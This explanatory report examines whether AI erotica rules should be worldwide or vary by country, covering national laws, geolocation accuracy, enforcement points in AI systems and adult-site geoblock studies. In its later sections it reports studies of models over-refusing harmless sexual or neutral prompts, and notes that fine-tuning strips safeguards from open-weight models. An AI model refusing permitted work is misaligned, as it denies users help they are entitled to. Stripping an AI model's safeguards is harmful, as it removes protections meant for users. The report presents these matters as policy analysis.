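# AI erotica: one worldwide standard or rules that change by country

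## The choice developers face and the laws behind it

AI erotica is sexual text, images, audio or role-play about fictional, consenting adults that a generative model produces at a user's request. It comes from chatbots, image generators and companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. Erotica and the laws on it are very old, but a publisher used to know roughly where a book would be sold. A model generates material for individual users in most countries, often from the same servers. Its developer has to decide whether adults may have such material at all, and whether the answer should depend on where they are.

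A worldwide standard applies one rule on sexual content to all adult users everywhere, whether the rule permits that content or forbids it. A locale-specific policy changes the rule according to the user's country, region or presumed culture.

Suppose adults in London, Houston, Tokyo, Jakarta and Shanghai each ask a chatbot for an explicit story about two invented adults, which nobody else will read. Three kinds of law could apply. Criminal obscenity law punishes making or spreading certain sexual material, sometimes regardless of the audience. Age-check law leaves the material legal for adults but requires the provider to keep children away from it. Law against non-consensual intimate images protects real people from others making or sharing sexual or undressed images of them without their consent. All three often treat text differently from images, so a provider's single rule for "sexual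 content" will usually be wrong for one or the other.

### Obscenity law

China has the clearest ban on AI erotica, and it applies even to users who prove they are adults. Article 363 of the Criminal Law punishes producing or disseminating obscene articles for profit, with up to three years in prison in ordinary cases and up to life in the gravest. Article 364 covers dissemination without profit. The definition in Article 367 includes books as well as films and pictures, so text alone can be obscene. It exempts medical and scientific works, and works of artistic value that contain erotic passages, but a story that someone orders for arousal is unlikely to qualify for either exemption. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI separately prohibit services open to the public in mainland China from generating obscene content. Prosecutors in Shanghai have already used the obscenity offence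 against the makers of a companion chatbot.

Indonesian law also rules out AI erotica. Law 44 of 2008 on Pornography defines pornography to include pictures, cartoons, animation, writing and even conversation, if the material contains obscenity that violates the moral norms of society. The drafters presumably had telephone lines and chat rooms in mind, but "conversation" also fits a chatbot. The official commentary on the law exempts a person who makes such material for private use, which may protect the user but does not obviously protect a company that supplies it to the public. The country's new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026, sets six months to ten years in prison for producing or providing pornography. The state can also cut off a service. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) recounts how Indonesia and Malaysia both did this to Grok,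 the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

The outcome in Tokyo is harder to predict. Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code punishes distributing obscene documents, drawings or electronic records with up to two years in prison. The law formally covers text, and in 1957 the Supreme Court upheld convictions over a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. But explicit novels now sell openly, and enforcement concentrates on pictures of uncovered genitals, which is why Japanese publishers blur them. The story would probably be allowed, while an unblurred illustration of the same scene would not. Hosting the service abroad might not protect the developer. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction over obscene videos that customers downloaded from servers in the United States, reasoning that a customer's automatic download is still distribution by the seller. It is unclear how far that reasoning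 applies to new text that a model writes for one reader.

American obscenity law rests on *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about unsolicited brochures for sexually explicit books. The Supreme Court held that a work is obscene, and so outside the First Amendment's protection of speech, only if it meets every part of this test:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest (roughly, a shameful or morbid interest in sex);
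- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

American obscenity law is partly local because it relies on "community standards." Chief Justice Burger, writing for a five-justice majority, rejected a single national standard on the grounds that the people of Maine or Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas or New York tolerates. The Court later limited this rule in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), holding that a work's value does not depend on local opinion. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about which community's standards juries should apply to material on the internet. The Ninth Circuit chose a national standard in 2009, and the Eleventh Circuit kept a local one in 2010.

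On the same day as *Miller*, the Court held in *Kaplan v. California* that a book with no illustrations could be obscene under this test. Prosecutions over written fiction about adults are now rare, though, and an ordinary explicit story about two consenting people is unlikely to be found obscene in Houston. A provider still faces some risk because it cannot know in advance which community's jury would judge the story.

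In England, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it an offence to publish an article that, taken as a whole, tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read or see it. The Act covers text, and in *R v Smith* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that typing to one other person in an internet chat could count as publication. Since 2019, however, Crown Prosecution Service guidance has steered prosecutors away from material that shows lawful, consensual acts to an adult audience, so obscenity law is a small risk for the London request. Parliament has been tougher on pictures. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, adds offences of possessing and publishing certain pornographic images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

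### Age-check law

In Houston and London, the adult can very probably have the story. The practical question is whether the provider must first confirm that the user is an adult.

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornography websites to verify users' ages rather than take their word for it. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, count 25 states with such laws in force three years later. The Texas statute, H.B. 1181, applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors", a definition that adapts the *Miller* test to a young audience. The statute has no exception for text. The one-third threshold suits a video site, but it is harder to apply to AI services. A general-purpose assistant that mostly drafts emails and code probably falls well below that threshold,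 while an app built for sexual role-play may exceed it. It is hard to see how anyone would measure the proportion, because the content does not exist until a user types something.

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the Texas law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. The argument was mostly about how strictly judges should review such a law. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Court had applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard, to a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, and struck it down. In *Paxton*, the majority applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental to the aim of protecting children. Liu and Scheffler explain that a law meets this standard if the government's interest would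 be achieved less effectively without it and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have kept strict scrutiny because adults have a right to this material and the law restricts their access to it.

The ruling established that a state may require proof of age before an adult can view material that is obscene for minors. It gave states no power to refuse the material to an adult who supplies the proof, and it left the *Miller* test unchanged. It also did not settle which method of checking age is best, and the choice matters to users. Sixteen of the 25 states list government identity documents among the accepted methods. Liu and Scheffler point to the risks of surveillance and data breaches, and to adults who avoid lawful material because they will not hand over a passport.

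Britain has one national rule, which treats text differently from all other content. Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers services that publish or display pornographic content themselves. Section 79 includes content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it, and however briefly, so keeping no gallery does not exempt an image generator. Under section 81, which took effect on 17 January 2025, the provider must use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. It must also keep a written record of its methods and publish a summary.

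The same section 79 excludes content that "consists only of text", with or without emoji or a harmless animated picture, so the London story triggers no duty under Part 5. The duty applies if the chatbot adds a pornographic illustration. It also seems to apply if the chatbot reads the story aloud, since a recording is not text, and *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), by Ofcom, the British communications regulator that enforces the Act, lists audio beside images and video. A developer with a voice mode could therefore have a duty when a user listens to the story but not when the user reads it.

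Other parts of the Act can also apply to chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in a February update that a chatbot is unregulated only if users interact with nobody but the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A site where users share their chats or pictures with each other is a user-to-user service. It must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, protect them from pornography, though text-only pornography is again exempt. These child-protection duties came fully into force on 25 July 2025, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026).

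A company falls under Part 5 if its service has a significant number of users in the United Kingdom or treats them as a target market, even if it has no British office. Section 80 gives no figure for "significant". Ofcom has been willing to look at companion chatbots with a modest British following. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which provides the companion chatbot Joi.com, over whether it used highly effective age checks to keep children from pornographic content, as Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) describes. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts Novi's audience at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, with between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain, or under 5 per cent of the total. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, which is out of proportion to such a share.

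The exception for text may not last, at least where children are concerned. In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would keep under-18s away from chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, which she made to Parliament as technology secretary, said that general-purpose chatbots would face limits too. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, describes the target as sexual or romantic role-play and "intimate functionalities". Those terms describe what a chatbot does, whatever the medium, so they would presumably cover typed role-play. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described the ban as a plan.

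Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 separately lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, but only to deal with illegal content and serious offences, so it would not cover a lawful story for an adult. The children's ban is more likely to be made under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which, as Osborne Clarke explain, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features. These plans would make it more likely that the adult in London has to prove her age to get the story, but none would forbid it to her.

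### Law against non-consensual intimate images

The two characters in the story are invented, so this third body of law does not apply to the request. It would apply if the user uploaded a photograph of a colleague and asked for a nude.

Ofcom notes that sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is a crime in Britain, even if a machine made the image, and that creating or requesting one has also been a crime since 6 February 2026. Osborne Clarke describe new offences in the Crime and Policing Act of making or supplying a generator of such images, which apply to companies as well as individuals, and a duty on platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes publishing such images a crime and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing them.

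These statutes cover only images. An explicit written story about a real, named person falls outside them, though it may be harassment or defamation, so a provider that wants to forbid such stories needs its own rule. The user's age is no defence to any of these offences, and the harm to the person in the picture does not depend on local attitudes to pornography. Governments that disagree about erotica agree fairly widely about non-consensual images, which makes these, along with child abuse material, the obvious content for a company to prohibit everywhere.

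### How old the user is, and where the user is

Age checks and location checks can both block a user, and public debate often confuses them. Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating whether a user is an adult. A geoblock is a technical restriction that withholds a service, feature or item from users who appear to be in a given place. A forty-year-old in Shanghai would pass an age check, but the provider is still not allowed to supply an erotic story there. Adults in Houston may have the same story, but a fifteen-year-old there should not get it.

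Age checks and location checks serve different laws. A company that verified every user's age by a method acceptable to both Ofcom and Texas could meet the age-check laws of the UK and Texas without knowing where its users were. Age checks would not make the material legal in Indonesia, so the company would have to know which users were there and block them, or else withhold the material from everyone.

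Age checks are complicated in practice because the laws requiring them are territorial. The duties in Part 5 extend only to the design, operation and use of a service in the United Kingdom. A provider may therefore demand proof of age only from British users, but it must first work out who is in Britain. Major pornography sites have blocked British users rather than check their ages, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK eyes rapid ban on under social media for under 16s* (2026), and users get round those blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country by routing their connection through a server there. Such blocks deny British adults access because of a law meant to protect children, while a teenager with a VPN may reach a version of the site that requires no proof of age.

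### The options

A developer facing these laws has roughly six options. The table covers the cost of each, but not whether it is fair to the people it affects.

| Option | What it costs | Whom it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid everywhere | Lost custom, and refusals of material that is legal in many places | Adults in permissive countries |
| Permit to adults everywhere | Age checks for all, and the risk of prosecution or blocking where the law forbids the material | Every adult who must prove their age; staff and users in restrictive countries |
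| Keep a worldwide minimum and add local limits | Legal research country by country, and a way to locate each user | Adults in restrictive countries; travellers and VPN users, whom the system may misplace |
| Follow the strictest country served | The same refusals as a ban, if one country served has a ban | Adults everywhere, under a law that most of them had no vote on |
| Leave a country | The whole market there | All users in that country, including those who never wanted erotica |
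| Let each adult choose | Age checks and settings that work, with no protection from local law | Adults who want the material, and adults who want never to see it |

Several of these options overlap. For a company that serves Indonesia, following the strictest country's law means forbidding the story everywhere, so its users could not tell that policy from a ban on principle. The two policies would have different results only if Indonesian law changed or the company left. A developer can also choose different options for text and pictures. For example, it might allow adults to have written erotica in most of the world but generate no explicit images for anyone.

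Letting each adult choose is not a fully separate option, because users can choose only within what local law allows. If a user in Jakarta switches on a setting for erotica, that is not a defence for the company that supplied the story. Personal choice fits best with a worldwide minimum standard and local limits. That combination comes closest to satisfying every law at once, but it also depends most on the company knowing where each user is.

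## How a service locates a user and applies a local rule

A website cannot directly observe which country a user is in, so it infers the country from signals such as a network address or a phone number. These signals differ in how often they give the wrong country and in how much else they reveal about the user. A developer that wants a local rule on erotica has to choose which signal to use and which part of its system will apply the rule.

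### IP address

Every device that connects to a service gives it an IP address, the number to which the service sends its replies. IP geolocation looks up that number in a database that pairs ranges of addresses with places. Judging by the sample on IPinfo's *IP Geolocation* page, a typical result contains a country, region, city, postcode and coordinates. The country is the easiest part to get right. Regional registries give large blocks of addresses to internet providers, and most providers serve one country, according to *IP geolocation accuracy*, a page by the database vendor MaxMind.

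In *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), Nabi, Bliton and colleagues tested four databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using schools and measurement devices whose locations they already knew. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Many of these errors put a connection just over a border, for example in France instead of Germany. A few were much larger, such as when two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

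The databases were far less accurate at locating users within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, where operators route customers from a wide area through shared equipment. In Asia, the databases missed by more than 100 km in over half of the observations. Errors this large are a serious problem for a rule that covers only Louisiana, though they hardly affect one that covers all of Indonesia.

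Nabi and colleagues measured distances, so the available figures for states come from vendors. MaxMind puts accuracy for a state or province at 55 to 80 per cent, depending on the country. Okta, a login company, reports its supplier's figures in *Accuracy of IP Geolocation* as 99.8 per cent for countries and 80 per cent for American states. Vendors have little reason to understate their accuracy, and even 80 per cent means that one user in five appears to be in the wrong state.

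None of these figures covers VPNs, which cause the most important failure. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that looked like VPNs or other shared connections before testing. A database can locate a VPN server correctly and still be wrong about where the user is. A service can refuse connections from known VPN servers, but this also blocks employees on company networks and people who use a VPN for privacy.

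Regulators disagree about how responsible providers are for users who get around location blocks. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) lets providers block British IP addresses instead of complying with the Online Safety Act. Providers that do so must maintain the block consistently and must not promote ways around it, such as by linking to a VPN. According to a critical Techdirt article from July 2026, Australia's online safety regulator has gone further and begun to treat VPN use itself as a compliance problem. Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, argues that closing every workaround would require more identity checks, network surveillance and control of devices than most liberal democracies would accept.

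An IP lookup reduces the user's privacy only a little, because the service receives the address anyway. The risk grows if the company stores the address with a record of sexual conversations.

### Accounts, phone numbers and device location

Nobody seems to have published a test of the other signals on the scale of Nabi and colleagues' work. The weaknesses of these signals mostly follow from how they operate.

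Users often choose their account country from a menu, so they can lie about it. A payment card is better evidence, since its first digits identify the issuing bank and the billing address may include a state. But the card shows where someone banks, which may not be where they are, and people on a free plan have no card on file. Billing also attaches a legal name to the account, which a user may mind more when the account contains erotica.

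Apple and Google assign each app-store account to a country, and an app can read that country without learning the user's name or address. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, point out that moving an account to another jurisdiction is much harder than starting a VPN. The store region is therefore fairly resistant to casual evasion. However, it does not identify an American state, and it is unavailable when someone uses the service through a web browser.

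A phone number begins with a country code, and a text message can confirm that the user controls the number. Some countries share a code, as the United States, Canada and several Caribbean countries do with +1. American area codes once gave a fair idea of the user's state, but people now keep their numbers when they move. Anyone can also rent a foreign number online. Collecting phone numbers greatly reduces privacy, because a number stays with a person for years and many governments require buyers of SIM cards to show identification.

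Device location combines satellite positioning with nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. Outdoors it is usually accurate to within several metres, which is enough to identify the country or state of anyone who isn't very close to a border. American betting apps use it for that reason. It fails when the user refuses permission or runs software that reports a false position, and a desktop computer may provide only a rough estimate. It is also the most intrusive signal, since precise coordinates can reveal a home address. A careful service would have the device work out the country and send only that, but the company would then have to trust the result.

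### When the signals disagree

A Londoner spending a week in Jakarta might have a British card, phone number and app store account but use hotel Wi-Fi with an Indonesian IP address. A developer who wants to obey Indonesian law would use the Wi-Fi address to locate her, because criminal law generally applies to what happens in a country's territory. But if she switches to her British phone's mobile data, her IP address may become British, because operators often route roaming customers through their home network. The developer must also decide whether to let her open, in Jakarta, a story she saved in London.

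Conversely, an Indonesian who has settled in London may still have an Indonesian bank card and app-store account, although British law lets him read the story. A rule based on either signal would apply Indonesian law to him.

A developer can combine several location signals, but how it combines them determines which users it wrongly blocks or allows. If it blocks a user whenever any signal points to Indonesia, it catches more VPN users in Jakarta but also blocks an Indonesian emigrant in London. If it blocks only when every signal points to Indonesia, the emigrant can get erotica, but so can a Londoner staying in a Jakarta hotel.

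A service can place users near a border in the wrong jurisdiction even when they haven't travelled. A phone can connect to a mast on the other side, and Kansas City extends across a state line. Device location would help most in these cases, but the company would have to collect precise locations from everyone near a border just to find out which rule applies.

### How many users a block gets wrong

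Suppose a service has a million users in a country that forbids AI erotica and 20 million users elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and so are the following assumptions:

- 10 per cent of users everywhere are on a VPN;
- everyone on a VPN inside the restricting country uses a server abroad;
- 1 per cent of VPN users elsewhere happen to use a server inside the restricting country;
- the database names the wrong country for 0.5 per cent of people without a VPN;
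- one in twenty of the people elsewhere whom the database misplaces lands in the restricting country.

The block misses all 100,000 VPN users in the country. It also misses 0.5 per cent of the remaining 900,000, or 4,500 people, which makes 104,500 in total.

Outside the restricting country, 18 million people don't use a VPN. The database misplaces 90,000 of them, including 4,500 whom it puts in the restricting country. Another 2 million people outside the country use a VPN, and 1 per cent of them, or 20,000, appear to be inside it because their VPN server is there. The service therefore blocks 24,500 people by mistake.

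The table repeats the calculation for a block that covers one state, with the other 20 million users elsewhere in the same country. The only assumption that changes is the error rate, which rises to 20 per cent in line with Okta's figure for American states.

| | Country block, 0.5% error | State block, 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed because of a VPN | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Missed because of a database error | 4,500 | 180,000 |
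| **Total missed** | **104,500** | **280,000** |
| Blocked by mistake because of a VPN | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Blocked by mistake because of a database error | 4,500 | 180,000 |
| **Total blocked by mistake** | **24,500** | **200,000** |

When a service identifies a user's country, nearly all the misses come from VPNs, so a perfect database would reduce them only from 104,500 to 100,000. When it identifies the user's state, the database causes most of the errors, and more than a fifth of the people the service blocks are not in that state. A company with different rules for different American states therefore has a much stronger reason to ask for device location than one whose rules change only at national borders.

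The 10 per cent figure for VPNs probably understates how many people who want the forbidden material can get around the block, because they have more reason than other users to install one.

### Language is a poor substitute for place

A user's language does not reliably show which country's rule applies, even though a chatbot can always detect it. Arabic is spoken in countries with different laws and habits, and a request in English could come from any of the five cities in the earlier example. The Indonesian in London may prefer to write in Indonesian for the rest of his life.

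On other subjects, models already make the mistake of assuming which country's rules apply. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about matters such as taxes and unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of replies to English prompts were based on American rules and 53.3 per cent of replies to Chinese prompts were based on China's. The pattern appeared in models from both countries. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask where the user is or state which place its answer covers. The same advice would suit a chatbot that has to apply a local rule on erotica.

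Language is no more reliable a guide to someone's culture. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' judgements of everyday behaviour in different societies with survey answers from those societies. Prompts in local languages made the models distinguish more sharply between societies. In a closer test of four societies, these sharper distinctions matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that switching to a user's native language while keeping the stated country the same made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. A developer that relied on such shifts to set its sexual policy would get different policies from different models.

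No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether models refuse requests for adult erotica more often in one language, or for one stated country, than another. The closest result on language is in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which used harmless prompts that a model might mistake for forbidden ones. Among 200 such prompts about sex, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model refused 9 per cent in French and 6 per cent in German. Google's Gemma 4 E4B refused 3 and 2 per cent respectively. Llama's gap is six prompts, which could easily be chance.

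*From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to attribute emotions to people of different nationalities. Llama 3.2 refused noticeably more often when the prompt mentioned North Korea or Saudi Arabia, including when the content was potentially suggestive. This is some evidence that naming a country in a prompt can make a model more likely to refuse suggestive content, but attributing emotions is a very different task from writing erotica.

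Larger gaps between languages have turned up with other subjects. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none of the same prompts in Swahili. If something similar happens with erotica, a company could accidentally have a locale-specific policy that is stricter for English speakers, and it would have to test each language to find out.

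### Where the rule sits in the system

Once a service has decided which country a user is in, it can apply the local rule at several points between the request and the finished answer.

**Blocking the whole service** happens before any model runs, so it works equally well for text, images and voice. It is also the least targeted method. The adult in Jakarta, who never meant to request an erotic story, would lose help with email and code because a court might object to such a story.

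**Switching off a feature** is narrower and works best for images and voice, which usually have their own software. X promised this kind of block on Grok's editing of real people's photographs, according to The Independent's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*. Typed erotica is harder to remove this way because the same model writes all the other text. An app can hide an "adult mode" button in Indonesia, but the model could still write an erotic story if the user asked for one.

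**Changing the model's instructions** deals with that problem more directly. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, which is text from the developer that precedes the conversation, and the service can insert a different one for each country. This method suits text, and also voice when a language model composes the words first. It controls pictures only indirectly, through the description that the chatbot passes to the image generator.

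In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) tested this method with rules for several invented clients, including a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that did not want alcohol in its stories. They asked for a story about a character who opens a bar. A small Llama model with the rules and five examples in its prompt still described cold beer and wine. A model they had trained to follow such rules described juice, coffee and tea instead. They also scored models on giving helpful answers that kept to the rules. Putting the rules in the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.281 to 0.251. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so a local prompt may work with them, but these results are a reason to test it.

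A prompt can also make a model too cautious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reran its harmless sexual prompts with a prefix placing them in a supreme court context. Llama's refusal rate rose from 9 to 56 per cent in French and from 6 to 59 per cent in German. A system prompt that quotes Indonesia's pornography law might lead a model to refuse questions about contraception. The effect may also vary by language. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found, across 13 models, that the language of a conversation affects how well a model follows higher-priority instructions over lower-priority ones.

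**Filtering** uses separate software to check the request, the answer or both. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text filter that takes a written policy with the material to check and reports whether the material breaks the policy, and which rule. A service could give such a filter Indonesian rules for one user and British rules for another. However, Zhao and colleagues grouped their test data by language, with one category for Arabic and one for Spanish, so a company would have to reorganise the rules by country. Borderline cases are also difficult. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that the filters perform poorly on culturally specific risks and that a fixed cut-off between safe and unsafe gives poor results.

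A service can filter image generation at several stages. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters, including one that checks the user's words and another that compares the model's numerical encoding of those words with forbidden concepts. It also examined a method that steers the picture away from such concepts as it forms. A service can also inspect the finished picture, which is the most direct way to apply a rule about what is visible. For users in Japan, it could blur genitals, as Japanese publishers already do, and leave the same picture unblurred elsewhere.

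Voice is the hardest medium to filter. The service can check the script before speaking it, but the delay spoils a live conversation. If it checks while the voice is speaking, the user may hear a forbidden sentence before the service can block it. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, which can make innocent words sexual.

**Serving a separately trained model** builds the rule into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) found in *IndoSafety* that existing models made for Indonesia often gave unsafe answers, especially in colloquial Indonesian and local languages. Further training on examples that reflected Indonesian norms made the answers considerably safer without making the models worse at other tasks. This approach can suit any medium, but the developer must retrain and retest each version whenever the law or the base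 model changes. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) proposes a variant that takes fewer resources, in which one network generates small model add-ons for whatever set of policies the operator selects. One of its sample policies covers sexual content and lets the model answer an explicit request with a milder version.

For written erotica, a country-specific prompt and a filter are probably the most practical choice, since the filter can catch some of what the prompt misses. For pictures and speech, switching off the explicit feature is simpler and less likely to let explicit material through.

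### Models that other people run

All of this applies when the developer deals directly with the user. But many businesses build products on a developer's programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. If a company in Singapore runs a companion app this way for customers in Jakarta, the developer may see only the address of a server in Singapore. The developer can require the company by contract to obey local law, or ask it to attach the user's country to each request, but has to trust the country the company reports.

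Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement. The business writes the rules it wants, the developer reviews them and edits them if necessary, and the business then gets access only to a version of the model that runs under the approved rules. During that review, the developer could ask for separate rules for each country, but the business would still determine which country each customer is in.

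A developer has less control over where people use an open-weight model than a hosted one, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. The developer could geoblock the download page, but users can get the files through a VPN or copy them from someone else. The downloaded model needs no internet connection, so there may be no IP address to look up. A licence can forbid certain uses in certain countries, but to enforce it, someone has to discover the breach and sue.

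Training the refusals into the weights only delays a determined user. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling models while they run and concludes that fine-tuning, a further round of training, removes the controls inside the model, but that controls on the platform hosting it can survive. A website that offers an open-weight model to the public can therefore still apply local rules, because it can locate and block visitors. Those controls don't cover a copy on someone's own computer, so the adult in Jakarta who has one can generate the story whatever policy the developer adopts for its own service.

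## Adult websites: what happens when sexual content is blocked by place

The best measurements of how adults respond to a geoblock come from pornography websites. Since 2023, Pornhub has blocked visitors from most of the American states with age-check laws, and its owner, Aylo, has also restricted access in France, Britain and Australia. Aylo has mostly turned people away instead of checking their ages.

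### How Aylo withdrew

When Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, Pornhub stayed open there and used an outside company to check visitors' ages. On 1 May 2023, two days before Utah's law took effect, Pornhub instead blocked everyone whose IP address placed them in Utah.

By May 2026, Pornhub had closed in 23 of the 25 states with such laws, usually within a few days of the law taking effect, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026). Texas took longer because of a court challenge, and Pornhub left in March 2024, about two weeks after the state's attorney general sued Aylo. Pornhub remained open in Louisiana and in Ohio, where Aylo argues that the law's wording does not cover it. Pornhub closed in Iowa on 30 June 2026, according to Cybernews' *Iowa Pornhub and other porn sites are now blocked*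 (2026).

The next two largest video sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub was too prominent to do the same, especially after an earlier scandal over child abuse videos. A Czech company owns XVideos and XNXX, and it was unclear whether American states could sue it. Florida and other states have since tried.

Aylo at first complied with Britain's age-check duty, which took effect in July 2025. For six months, visitors had to prove their age, for example with a credit card or an identity document. Aylo then announced that from 2 February 2026 it would let only people who had already proved their age log in and would block everyone else, according to 404 Media's *Many UK Users Soon Won't Be Able to Access Pornhub*.

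Aylo said the Online Safety Act had "diverted traffic to darker, unregulated corners of the internet" and failed to protect children, according to AFP's *UK watchdog opens probe into Pornhub age checks*. The company also had a commercial reason to object. Biometric Update reported that Pornhub's British traffic had collapsed, and rivals that skipped the checks could attract its visitors. Aylo wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to check ages on the device instead, which would spare websites most of the work.

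Apple's spring 2026 update for British iPhones and iPads asks users to confirm with a credit card or an identity document that they are adults. On 5 May, Aylo, which owns Pornhub, reopened its sites to people who had passed that check. This was its first return to a market it had restricted over an age-check law, according to 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again*. New visitors on Android phones and Windows computers were still blocked. In Australia, Pornhub withdrew explicit videos in March 2026 and restored them in October for adults with a verified Apple device, as Information Age's *Pornhub is back in Australia* (2026) reports.

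Ofcom was wary of the British arrangement from the start and said that websites, not device makers, are responsible for keeping children out (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*). On 23 September 2026, it opened a formal investigation into Aylo. It suspects that the company did too little testing before relying on Apple's signal, and it will also examine whether Aylo properly assessed how likely children are to use the site. It will not rule on Apple's own checks. The investigation was still open in November, and Ofcom had found no breach of the law.

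### What people did when Pornhub closed

Brown and colleagues used unusually direct evidence, browsing records from about 555,000 phones, tablets and computers in the United States from 2022 to 2024. The research company Comscore collected the records by compensating people, often with free software, for installing a program that logs which websites they visit and for how long. Comscore knows where its participants live, so a device in Texas still counted as being in Texas when its owner used a VPN.

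The researchers followed each state from 16 weeks before Pornhub closed there until eight weeks after. They compared the change in viewing with the change over the same weeks in states where Pornhub was still open. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as a holiday. The comparison would mislead only if viewing in the blocked states had been about to diverge for some other reason, which is less likely because the two groups had moved closely together beforehand.

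Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, but time on all adult sites together fell by only about 8 per cent. To trace the time that moved from Pornhub to other sites, the researchers sorted the 25 largest sites into those that restricted access in some way and those that did not. Total time on the 25 sites fell by about 10 per cent. The table shows their breakdown, first for all 25 sites and then for only those that restricted access.

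| What happened to the viewing time | Per 100 hours on all 25 sites | Per 100 hours on the restricted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 | not applicable |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | 30 | 59 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 21 |
| Stopped | 10 | 21 |

The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding. That column is more useful to a company estimating the effect of its own geoblock, because half the hours in the other column come from sites that never blocked anyone. Roughly three-fifths of the time on restricted sites continued there, a fifth went to competitors and a fifth disappeared.

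Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure from visits to restricted sites by devices in states where those sites should have been unavailable. A VPN is the most likely explanation, but some visitors may have seen only the block notice, and a few may have passed a lawful age check on a site that offered one. Comscore's market areas also cross state lines, so some devices may have been assigned to the wrong state. The results barely changed when the researchers kept only areas with more than 80 per cent of their population in one state.

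The sample is a bigger concern, because computers made up 87 per cent of the devices, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92 per cent of its American visits come from mobile devices. The software also could not record private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. The exact split could therefore be rather different in the whole population. Eight weeks is also short, although viewing showed no sign of returning to its earlier level. Total time on adult sites was down by 0.2 minutes per device per week in the first month and 0.5 in the second.

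The results give little support to Aylo's complaint about darker corners of the internet, at least for American adults. Nearly all the time that users shifted to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the most popular sites in the world. The researchers found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25.

### What searches add

Two other studies used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for a large site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 per cent. Searches for VPN services had risen by 23.6 per cent.

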